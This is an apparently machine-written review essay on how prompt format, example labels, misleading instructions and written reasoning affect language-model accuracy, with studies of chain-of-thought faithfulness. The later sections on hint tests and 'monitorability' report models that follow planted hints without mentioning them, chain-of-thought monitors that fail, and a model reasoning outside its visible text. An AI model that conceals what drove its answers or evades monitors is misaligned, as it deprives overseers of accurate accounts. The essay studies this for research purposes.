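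"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification tasks, with ten random formats per task. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. On a task that involved identifying the kind of stereotype in a passage, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent. On other tasks, replacing Roman numerals with letters raised accuracy from 36.0 to 61.4 per cent, and replacing capitals with lower case raised it from 61.4 to 71.4 per cent.

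Luck widens the spread between formats, just as it raises the best score among forty prompts. If ten formats each had a true accuracy of 50 per cent and each was tested on a different set of 1,000 questions, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 5 points on average. Sclar and colleagues tested every format on the same questions, so luck matters less here, but a spread of 7.5 points is still much less remarkable than one of 76.

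Format still affected accuracy in larger and instruction-tuned models. With 320 formats per task, the median spread was 17.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5's spread reached 56.2 on one task. The effects were also hard to predict. When Sclar and colleagues changed a format in two small steps, accuracy kept moving in the same direction about a third of the time, as would be expected by chance. A format that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model only 56 to 61 per cent of the time.

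This makes comparisons between models fragile. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. When one beat the other by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that a different format would reverse the result by at least 2 points. They recommended reporting the range of scores over several plausible formats.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

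A change of prompt can lower a model's score without making its answers worse. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the programs that mark the answers. Some programs look for an exact wording. Others compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed options such as "A" and "B", without letting it write an answer. If a prompt makes the model likely to begin with "The correct option is", those probabilities may reveal little about the answer it would have given.

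Hua and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They scored the answers with the usual scoring programs, where these existed, and also with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

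The ranking of models also became more consistent across templates. The table gives the average correlation between different templates' rankings of the same four open models, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Hua and colleagues make a good case that scoring exaggerated the problem, but a correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond still leaves a lot of disagreement. The mathematics benchmark MATH also supports their diagnosis, because its scoring program recognises equivalent expressions and gave results about as stable as the judge's.

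Here too, a model's average score can stay stable across templates while its answers to individual questions change. Human raters marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. Across the 12 templates, the answers were all right or all wrong for 88 per cent of the questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, but for only 52 per cent of those from GPQA Diamond. The Wharton group found much the same with "please" and "I order you".

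Hua and colleagues did not rerun the models from 2023, so their experiment can't show how much of the 76-point spread came from scoring. Sclar and colleagues' results suggest that some of it did. When their program required the model to write the correct label, median spreads rose to between 12 and 28 points, and when accuracy was low, the model had often failed to give any valid label. For the stereotype task, they list what appears to be the same pair of formats under both scoring methods. The format without colons scored far higher than the other when the program compared probabilities, but much lower (33.2 against 61.2 per cent) when it read the model's output.

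The objection is weaker against the effects of order. If a model labels nearly every film review "Positive", more lenient scoring will not make its wrong labels correct. An answer in the wrong format is also a problem for a user whose software needs a fixed format, even if a human reader would accept the answer.

A language model that marks answers also needs a prompt. Hua and colleagues got almost the same results from two different judges, and people mostly agreed with the verdicts. But *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats the wording of the judging prompt, such as "Act as a judge" or "You are an expert evaluator", as another source of variation. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) offers another remedy. It still compares probabilities but scores each option by its most probable paraphrase, so an unusual wording counts less against a correct answer.

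### Newer measurements

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary with the model and with what the researchers change. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* reports that changing only the character between solved examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reworded the ARC questions, and two instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points overall, even though some of their wrong answers became right. Accuracy may have dropped because the models had seen the original wording in training, or because some paraphrases were less clear.

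Two studies found much smaller effects. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which a language model uses other software as tools. Rewording the instructions for those tools changed the model's accuracy by +0.17, −1.95 and +1.71 points in three subject areas. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which of two things they would attend to first, such as a watercolour or a spaniel in a raincoat when it starts to rain. It used 262 reworded prompts that two judges agreed had kept their original meaning. None of the four models shifted its choices by a statistically reliable amount.

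These tasks are narrow, and the studies may have missed shifts that were there. Still, the results suggest it would be wrong to assume that current models have 50-point swings because Llama 2 did. A model that performs well when an instruction is reworded may still be sensitive to the layout of its examples, and none of these studies establishes how the strongest models of 2026 behave across a wide range of tasks.

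### Examples with the wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether few-shot prompting works because the model learns from the pairing of each example with its answer. They replaced the correct labels with random ones, so "Beautiful film" might be labelled "Negative". The prompts had 16 examples each and covered 26 datasets, all classification or multiple-choice tasks. They tested six models, including the original GPT-3, using two methods for each, and count these as 12 models. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the text, and the channel method compares the probabilities of the text given each label.

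Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts without examples. Other changes lowered performance more, as the table shows.

| Change to the examples | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the correct set | 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels |
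| Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels (direct method) |
| Unrelated sentences in place of the inputs | 3 to 16 points lower than with random labels, in most set-ups |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | about as bad as no examples, or worse |

Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly showed the model which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how the text and labels were arranged. The model had already learned in training to associate praise with the word "positive". This fits Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 suggestion that examples point to a task the model has already learned. Theories of in-context learning have to explain both this result and its exceptions.

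With two possible labels, about half of randomly assigned labels will be correct by chance, so random labels are a weaker test than they sound. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) also tested prompts with all incorrect labels and examined each task separately. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy at detecting hate speech differed by as much as 80 points between prompts with all correct and all incorrect labels. Min and colleagues had themselves reported a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and random labels on a set of financial news sentences.

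The 2022 reply also fitted a straight line to the results from 17 datasets:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

The slope β₁ is the number of points accuracy falls for each percentage-point drop in the share of correct labels. It was 0.309 on average, so making half the labels wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points. For hate speech it was 0.815, which would mean a drop of about 41 points. For a few datasets it was slightly negative.

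Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of method. The reply used the direct method, while the channel method and Zhao and colleagues' calibration both reduced sensitivity to wrong labels. The task matters too, because wrong labels can't lower performance much if the model does little better than guessing even with correct ones. This was true of most of the datasets with slopes below 0.1, and averaging over such tasks makes labels look unimportant.

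Model size explains more of the difference. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. Small models kept using the words' ordinary meanings, while large ones could follow the flipped examples. The study also tested unrelated labels, such as "foo" and "bar", which a model could use correctly only by learning from the pairings. This ability also appeared mainly in larger models. The study covered several model families, including GPT-3 and PaLM.

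If a model has learned from examples with flipped labels, it will call a good film "negative", and a program that scores answers against the original labels will mark this wrong. A high score can therefore mean that the model has failed to learn from its examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that flipping the labels usually made Llama and Falcon models significantly worse by this measure, at least on tasks where they had done better than guessing, so the pairing of examples with labels did influence their answers.

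These results are consistent if examples can both identify a familiar task and teach a new rule. For film reviews, a small model may only need the examples to identify the task, so random labels do little harm. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", it has to learn the rule from the examples and may be unable to. Larger models seem better at learning the rule. According to the 2023 study of larger models, instruction tuning strengthens the use of new pairings, but it strengthens the reliance on ordinary word meanings more.

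### Misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, varied the instructions, as Min and colleagues varied the labels. The task was to decide whether one piece of text implies another. A good prompt put a question such as "Are we justified in saying that" between the two texts. A misleading prompt contained a question about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. An irrelevant prompt contained a remark about how long to boil bonito flakes, and an empty one contained only the two texts. The answer was "yes" or "no" for every prompt.

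When GPT-3 was given 16 solved examples, its accuracy was practically the same with the good, misleading and irrelevant prompts, and clearly lower only with the empty ones. Several other models also did as well with irrelevant instructions as with good ones. Those results are weaker evidence about prompting because the researchers trained these models' weights on the examples, which can teach a model the task regardless of the instruction.

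The result for T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, avoids this problem because the model was given no solved examples and no further training on the task. It was right 78 per cent of the time with both the good question and "Is that grammatically correct?" When a complaint about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction, it was still right 72 per cent of the time.

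Webson and Pavlick's results can't be explained entirely by models ignoring instructions, because models did worse with empty prompts than with irrelevant ones, and T0++ did better on average with good instructions than with any other kind. The words for the answer mattered more than the instruction. When Webson and Pavlick trained the smaller model ALBERT on 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered its median accuracy by 22 points. Perhaps two related statements followed by a choice between "yes" and "no" were enough to suggest the task.

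The grammar prompt shows why T0++'s success with the good prompt is weak evidence that it read the question and answered it. All the test sentences were grammatical, so the correct answer to the grammar question was always "yes". But T0++ got only 22 per cent of the pairs wrong on the original task, which the grammar prompt didn't mention and for which "no" was the correct answer for 47.3 per cent of the pairs. It must therefore have answered "no" to at least a quarter of all the pairs, and each of those answers was wrong for the grammar question.

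T0++ is an old model, and its mistakes are a poor guide to models with far more training in following instructions. But the same kind of check works on newer models. To test whether a prompt works because of what one of its sentences means, you can replace that sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length and rerun the same questions. If accuracy stays the same, the sentence's meaning is probably not why the prompt works, though the prompt may still be useful.

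## Experiments that change the written reasoning

Benchmark gains alone don't show that the content of the written steps causes the improvement, or that the steps reflect how the model reached its answer. In the muffin problem, writing 69 and 34 may let the model get to 103, but perhaps any extra tokens would have helped. The model could also have computed 103 before writing anything, then written a calculation that leads there. To separate these possibilities, researchers change the written steps and see how this affects the answer.

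### Solved examples with invalid steps

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), Wang, Min and colleagues tested whether the reasoning in solved examples has to be valid. The idea came from the finding that random labels in such examples did little harm. They took Wei and colleagues' worked examples and rewrote the steps by hand to make them invalid. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps for finding how many are left are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid steps start with how many more chocolates the sister has than Leah, 42 − 32 = 10, and continue with 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39. The 6 has no basis in the problem, but the final answer is still correct.

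The researchers also tried examples with irrelevant or scrambled steps. The table gives the accuracy of text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems.

| Reasoning in the solved examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Valid steps | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps about the right problem | 39.5 |
| Right numbers, with words from another problem | 32.8 |
| Right words, with unrelated numbers | 27.5 |
| Valid steps in scrambled order | 23.1 |
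| No steps, only answers | 15.4 |
| Unrelated words and unrelated numbers | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the model kept over 80 per cent of its accuracy with invalid reasoning steps. But it scored 15.4 per cent with no steps, so the gain over that baseline is a fairer measure. Valid steps added 33 points and invalid steps added 24, about 73 per cent as much. The 9-point difference is too large to attribute to chance.

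When the model reached the correct answer, its own steps were almost always valid, even though those in the examples were not. This suggests that the examples mainly prompt the model to write relevant steps in a sensible order, which it had already learned to do in training. When both the words and the numbers in the examples were unrelated to the question, the model often wrote about unrelated things, such as cats and dogs. Examples with unrelated numbers also ended in a wrong answer (21 for Leah's chocolates), which may account for part of the drop in those rows.

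*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing the language from the steps, leaving only numbers and symbols, had little effect on performance. This fits Sprague and colleagues' conclusion that written steps mostly help a model keep track of intermediate results. For the muffin problem, "23 × 3 = 69, 17 × 2 = 34, 69 + 34 = 103" should then work about as well as full sentences.

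### Dots in place of reasoning

A model does more computation for every token it writes, so a row of dots before the answer might help even though the dots contain no information. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, they replaced the chain of thought with dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for the question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any benchmark and slightly lowered it on some. On AQuA, the algebra benchmark, a real chain of thought had raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent.

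They also had a language model reword the steps without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all the tasks, so the benefit did not seem to depend on the exact wording either. For this model, it apparently came from the meaning of the steps.

A model can learn to use dots with the right training. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a tiny 34-million-parameter model on a puzzle about lists of digit groups. The model must determine whether any three groups add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the last three groups give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On lists of 12 groups, models that answered immediately were right 66 per cent of the time, close to guessing, while models with dots before the answer were right 100 per cent of the time.

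This result came from unusual training data. Half of the 10 million examples contained dots, and the other half contained written sums that a model could compute independently of one another. When Pfau and colleagues trained models only on examples with dots, the dots gave no advantage. Dots also didn't help in eight of nine training runs that used more natural solutions, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Most human explanations have this structure, which may be why the models of 2023 had not learned to use dots from ordinary text.

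Larger models have since begun to benefit from such filler tokens without special training. Ryan Greenblatt discovered this in several versions of Gemini and Claude, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). In his tests, 300 tokens of counting before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent on questions that require three linked facts.

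Brauer and colleagues looked for the same effect in two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The tasks included adding a number to a numerical fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, adding two such facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and solving a short system of equations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
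|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1 | 61.0 |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

Filler made of dots, numbers in order or the alphabet helped by similar amounts, while scrambled numbers and letters helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had not yet read the question. However, Qwen 3 480B, a model of comparable size, gained only a little on a task about letters in names and nothing on addition.

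Brauer and colleagues then examined the models' internals with the logit lens, which translates a model's internal values at each layer into the tokens they most closely match. For the sum of two facts, the first number appeared over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually appeared but the total did not.

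To check that these values affected the answer, the researchers copied the internal values at the dots from one question into another. The two questions might ask for different people's ages plus the same number. After they copied over 100 dots, the model gave the other question's answer 13 per cent of the time, and that answer generally became much more probable. The model therefore does some useful computation over tokens that give a reader no information. Lanham and colleagues' 2023 result still holds for the model they tested, but not for all later models.

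### Training on the wrong search records

The filler in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* was obviously empty. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on steps that looked meaningful but belonged to a different problem. The models had to find a route through a maze of 30 by 30 squares. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search, and a correct route.

The records came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next. For each one, it adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left, then explores the square with the lowest total. Every entry in a record has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether a model's record describes a possible A* search. Nobody can reliably check the long English reasoning of a model like DeepSeek-R1 in this way.

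The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 examples. For some models, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the search record from a different maze. The table shows results on 1,000 new mazes of the same kind as those in training. The last column gives the share of correct routes that followed a valid record.

| Kind of maze | Training examples | Mazes solved (%) | Valid records (%) |
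|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Routes only | 10.0 | – |
| Corridors without loops | Correct records | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Corridors without loops | Swapped records | 83.3 | 0 |
| Random walls, with loops | Correct records | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| Random walls, with loops | Swapped records | 89.1 | 0 |

Models trained on swapped records wrote searches unrelated to the maze they were given, yet did as well as models trained on unswapped records, or much better. Training on records helped much more than training on routes alone, but evidently not because the records described a search through the right maze.

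Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct routes whether or not the written steps were valid. For the model trained on correct records of mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct solutions that had valid records fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which irrelevant steps eliminated the whole gain. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues put a few examples in a prompt, while the maze models learned from half a million. Training on that many examples can teach a model to use tokens in ways unrelated to their usual meaning, whereas a model that is only continuing irrelevant text is likely to produce more of it.

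The maze models were not trained on any English, so they are weak evidence about what a large reasoning model does with a sentence such as "Wait, that can't be right." The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the mazes and got broadly similar results, though they note that its earlier training makes these results harder to interpret. Together, the experiments undermine the argument that written steps must be meaningful because they improve the answer.

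### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the steps it has written. They cut each chain of thought short after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer each time. If the model gave the same answer after the first of four sentences as it did after all four, the last three made no difference to that answer. The researchers call such reasoning post hoc, meaning it comes after the conclusion is already certain.

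In another test, a language model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2 per cent. The inserted mistake changed 24 per cent to 20, and the model then calculated 6 per cent. Since 6 was not an option, the model chose 4.67 per cent, although the correct 7.2 was slightly closer. Here the written steps clearly affected the answer.

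The table shows how much the answers depended on the steps in each test. A score of 0 would mean the model gave the same answer wherever the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake. Higher scores mean the answer changed more often.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) | Cutting | Inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
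| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, but less than 10 per cent of the time on the two science benchmarks in the table. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so they must have spoiled almost as many answers as they corrected. The LogiQA score alone would not have shown that the model was using its steps.

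Larger models relied less on their steps. On seven of the eight benchmarks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. In addition problems, the steps also mattered less for bigger models and easier sums, since a model that can add two numbers directly doesn't need to write out the carrying.

These tests measure whether the written reasoning influences the answer, which is only part of faithfulness. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model may have internally used the same method it would have written down. If the answer changes, the written steps matter, but they may still omit something else that influenced it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check a chain of thought against the model's internal reasoning because they had no independent way to see that reasoning.

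### Hints that the explanation leaves out

One way around this problem is to add something to the prompt that could sway the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, such as a suggested answer. Models often followed the bias but didn't mention it in their explanations. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) applied the same idea to early reasoning models.

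One of their questions is about which culture, previously known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Option A is Mississippian, the correct answer, and option B is Hohokam. Without a hint, the model chooses A. When the researchers put "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B" before the question, the model switches to B.

They next check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. One response counts as acknowledging it because the model writes that Mississippian seems to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. Another counts as a failure because the model writes that Hohokam culture is associated with the temple-mound builders and doesn't mention the professor. A second language model makes these judgements, with instructions not to accept a response that merely repeats the hint.

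Suppose the researchers ask 1,000 questions and the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them. If it acknowledges the hint's influence in 118 of those, its score is 118/200, or 59 per cent. The other 800 questions don't count. DeepSeek-R1's actual score with the professor hint was 59 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model.

The score includes some noise. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers to about 1 to 5 per cent of questions for reasons unrelated to the hint, such as prompt sensitivity. In the example, that would be 10 to 50 questions. Some of the new answers would match the hint by chance, and a model that did not mention the professor in those cases would not be leaving out a reason for its answer.

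How often models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the type of hint. When a black square marked the suggested option, R1 acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged changing its answer because of that reply.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six types of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation can still be incomplete.

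Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures for early reasoning models don't apply to all later ones. But three methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the measurement is imprecise.

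Young also searched for words that acknowledged the hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns a hint.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

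Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's computation involves a huge number of interacting values, and no short text could list everything that influenced it. They therefore sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

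faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled chains that led to the hinted answer, c is how many of them mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. The fraction is the chance that none of the k chosen chains mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this measure came close to 0.9 for the small model Gemma 3 4B when k was 16. When the hints were black squares or hidden data labels, more samples made little difference.

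The model could reach the figure of 0.9 even if it seldom mentioned the professor in any one chain. If each chain had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. Someone who read a single chain would still miss the hint most of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the professor, but it doesn't show that a particular chain without the mention is a fair account of the model's reasoning.

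Zaman and Srivastava make a stronger argument from another experiment, in which they found that a hint can affect the answer through the written steps even when the steps don't mention it. In the Hohokam example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write that the Hohokam are associated with temple mounds, and this sentence might then lead it to choose B. The reasoning would then be a real cause of the answer rather than an excuse added afterwards, but a reader would still misunderstand why the model had favoured Hohokam. For someone who wants to know whether the professor swayed the model, the omission matters whatever it is called.

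Hint tests can't give an overall percentage for how faithful a model's written reasoning is. They only measure whether the model mentions hints that researchers planted in multiple-choice questions, in cases where the hint changed the answer. A model could mention every hint and still misreport how it does algebra, or the other way round.

### When the reasoning has to be written down

A chain of thought may be useful for safety even if it isn't a full account of the model's reasoning. A person or program reading it might only need to notice signs of a particular problem, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a chain of thought reveals such signs. Emmons and colleagues, whose work Brauer and colleagues summarise, argue that monitorability should be higher when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out steps, because those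 steps must then contain at least some of the reasoning that produces the answer.

The experiments that cut the written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it lend this some support, because the model relied most on its steps in algebra, where it did badly without them. But a model can adopt the answer suggested in a professor's hint without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint is poor evidence about what it would leave out of a long calculation.

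However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring still failed on some chains that the model demonstrably needed to reach its answer, and so could not have written just to justify an answer it had already settled on. The paper proposes several levels of necessity, and also tests cases where the model needs the chain to process what the monitor is looking for. The distinction matters because a model might have to write down 69 and 34 to solve the muffin problem without having to write down that a note in the prompt had told it to round the total up.

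Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improve. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can solve, with no written steps, about half of the mathematics problems that take people around three and a half minutes. Work by Brauer and colleagues suggests that researchers may be able to inspect some of this unwritten computation directly. Their method recovered the intermediate values over filler tokens with 82 to 94 per cent accuracy, but it requires access to the model's internals and worked only on tasks with a few clearly defined values.

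*State over Tokens* (2025) describes written reasoning as a way for a model to keep its place in a long computation, using the tokens it has already produced much as a person might use marks on scrap paper. The marks can be essential to the result even if somebody else would misread them. The maze experiments show that, in at least some trained models, words can mean something different to the model than they do to people, although readers can easily assume the meanings are the same.

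Most users don't see the reasoning tokens. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against calling them thoughts, notes that OpenAI's products show a summary instead. The summary may be easier to read, but summarizing is another step that can lose information. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability, and according to press reports, the model does part of its reasoning outside the written text.

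## Theories of why examples and written steps help

Corrupting the examples or steps can show which parts of a prompt matter, but not why they help a program trained to predict text. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but fitting a theory to a known result is fairly easy. Using the theory to predict a result that nobody has seen yet is a harder test.

### Examples as evidence about a hidden task

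Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, discuss a prompt made of the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". In their account, the examples are evidence about which task the prompt contains, and the model's prediction is an average over the possible tasks:

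p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks the model could have picked up in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two, giving a person's nationality and giving their occupation, and that nationality has a probability of 0.2 before any examples. "Polish" follows "Marie Curie was" with probability 0.9 if the task is nationality and never if it is occupation, so without examples its probability is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Suppose also that a line like "Albert Einstein was German" is nine times as probable under the nationality task as under the occupation task. By Bayes' rule, each such line multiplies the odds of nationality by nine. One example raises the probability of that task to 0.69 and two raise it to 0.95, so the probability of "Polish" rises to 0.62 and then 0.86.

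Next-token training could produce this behaviour because most documents keep to one subject and form. A model that identifies a document as a biography early on will predict the rest better. Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for artificial text from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and produce a token at each. As the number of examples n grows, the weight of a wrong task relative to the right one shrinks like e^(rn), with r negative. In the invented case, r is −ln 9, or about −2.2.

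The proof requires the information in each example to outweigh the error caused by jumping between examples. A real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" as a prompt does, so each jump is misleading evidence about the kind of text. Longer examples contain more information, so they should help too, and part of that information comes from the inputs rather than from their pairing with the answers.

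Xie and colleagues then trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, with five hidden tasks. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as their theory implied. When the training text contained only one task, or random sequences of tokens, the models learned nothing from examples. But the theory did not explain why changing the order of four examples altered accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent, or why a 16-layer model learned better from examples than a 12-layer one (85 against 81 per cent) when both predicted ordinary text equally well.

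Xie and colleagues argued in 2021 that the inputs alone help to identify the task, and the next year Min and colleagues found that random labels did little harm. Nobody had forecast that experiment, but its result follows naturally from the theory, which deserves some credit for that. The theory fits the evidence about unfamiliar tasks less well. The small models failed when a prompt used a task that was missing from their training text, but large language models can learn to use "foo" and "bar" as labels. A defender could reply that large models learned during training to follow whatever labels the examples use. That may be true, but nobody can list the tasks a real model has learned, so the same reply could be made about almost any result.

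Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether real models update their predictions as Bayes' rule requires. If 6 of the first 10 patients in a drug trial recovered, a Bayesian statistician who started with no opinion about the recovery rate would give the next patient a 7/12 chance of recovering. If she first imagines an eleventh patient, her estimate for the twelfth is 8/13 when the imagined patient recovers and 7/13 when he doesn't. Weighted by the chances of those two outcomes, 7/12 and 5/12, her estimates average to 7/12 again. Bayes' rule requires this equality, called the martingale property, because an imagined patient provides no information.

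Falck and colleagues had Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue simple artificial data in the same way. The property held over short continuations, but over longer ones the predictions drifted in some settings, so the models were changing their forecasts based on data they had made up. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

That objection seems too broad when applied to Xie and colleagues. The martingale property must hold for a statistician who thinks the order of the patients carries no information, but in Xie and colleagues' artificial documents, the next token depends on what came just before. Falck and colleagues do rule out a simpler version of the theory, in which a model treats examples as interchangeable pieces of evidence. The large effects of example order had already made that version doubtful.

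### Induction heads

The Bayesian account describes what a model's predictions should look like, but not how the network computes them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed induction heads as a mechanism. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in each layer of a model, and an induction head is one that continues repeated patterns. If B came after A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely.

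An induction head can continue a meaningless sequence such as "fern clock seven mud fern", where each word is one token. In an early layer, one attention head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "clock" also records that "fern" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "fern", with this information at every earlier position. The match is at "clock", so the head puts most of its attention there and raises the probability of "clock" as the next token. If the program adds "clock" and runs the model again, the same operation makes "seven" likely. The operation doesn't depend on what the words mean or whether the sequence appeared in training.

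Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the gap grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot combine heads from different layers, showed neither change. Some predictions became worse after the change. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows the first two appearances of "Mrs", and the models got worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs".

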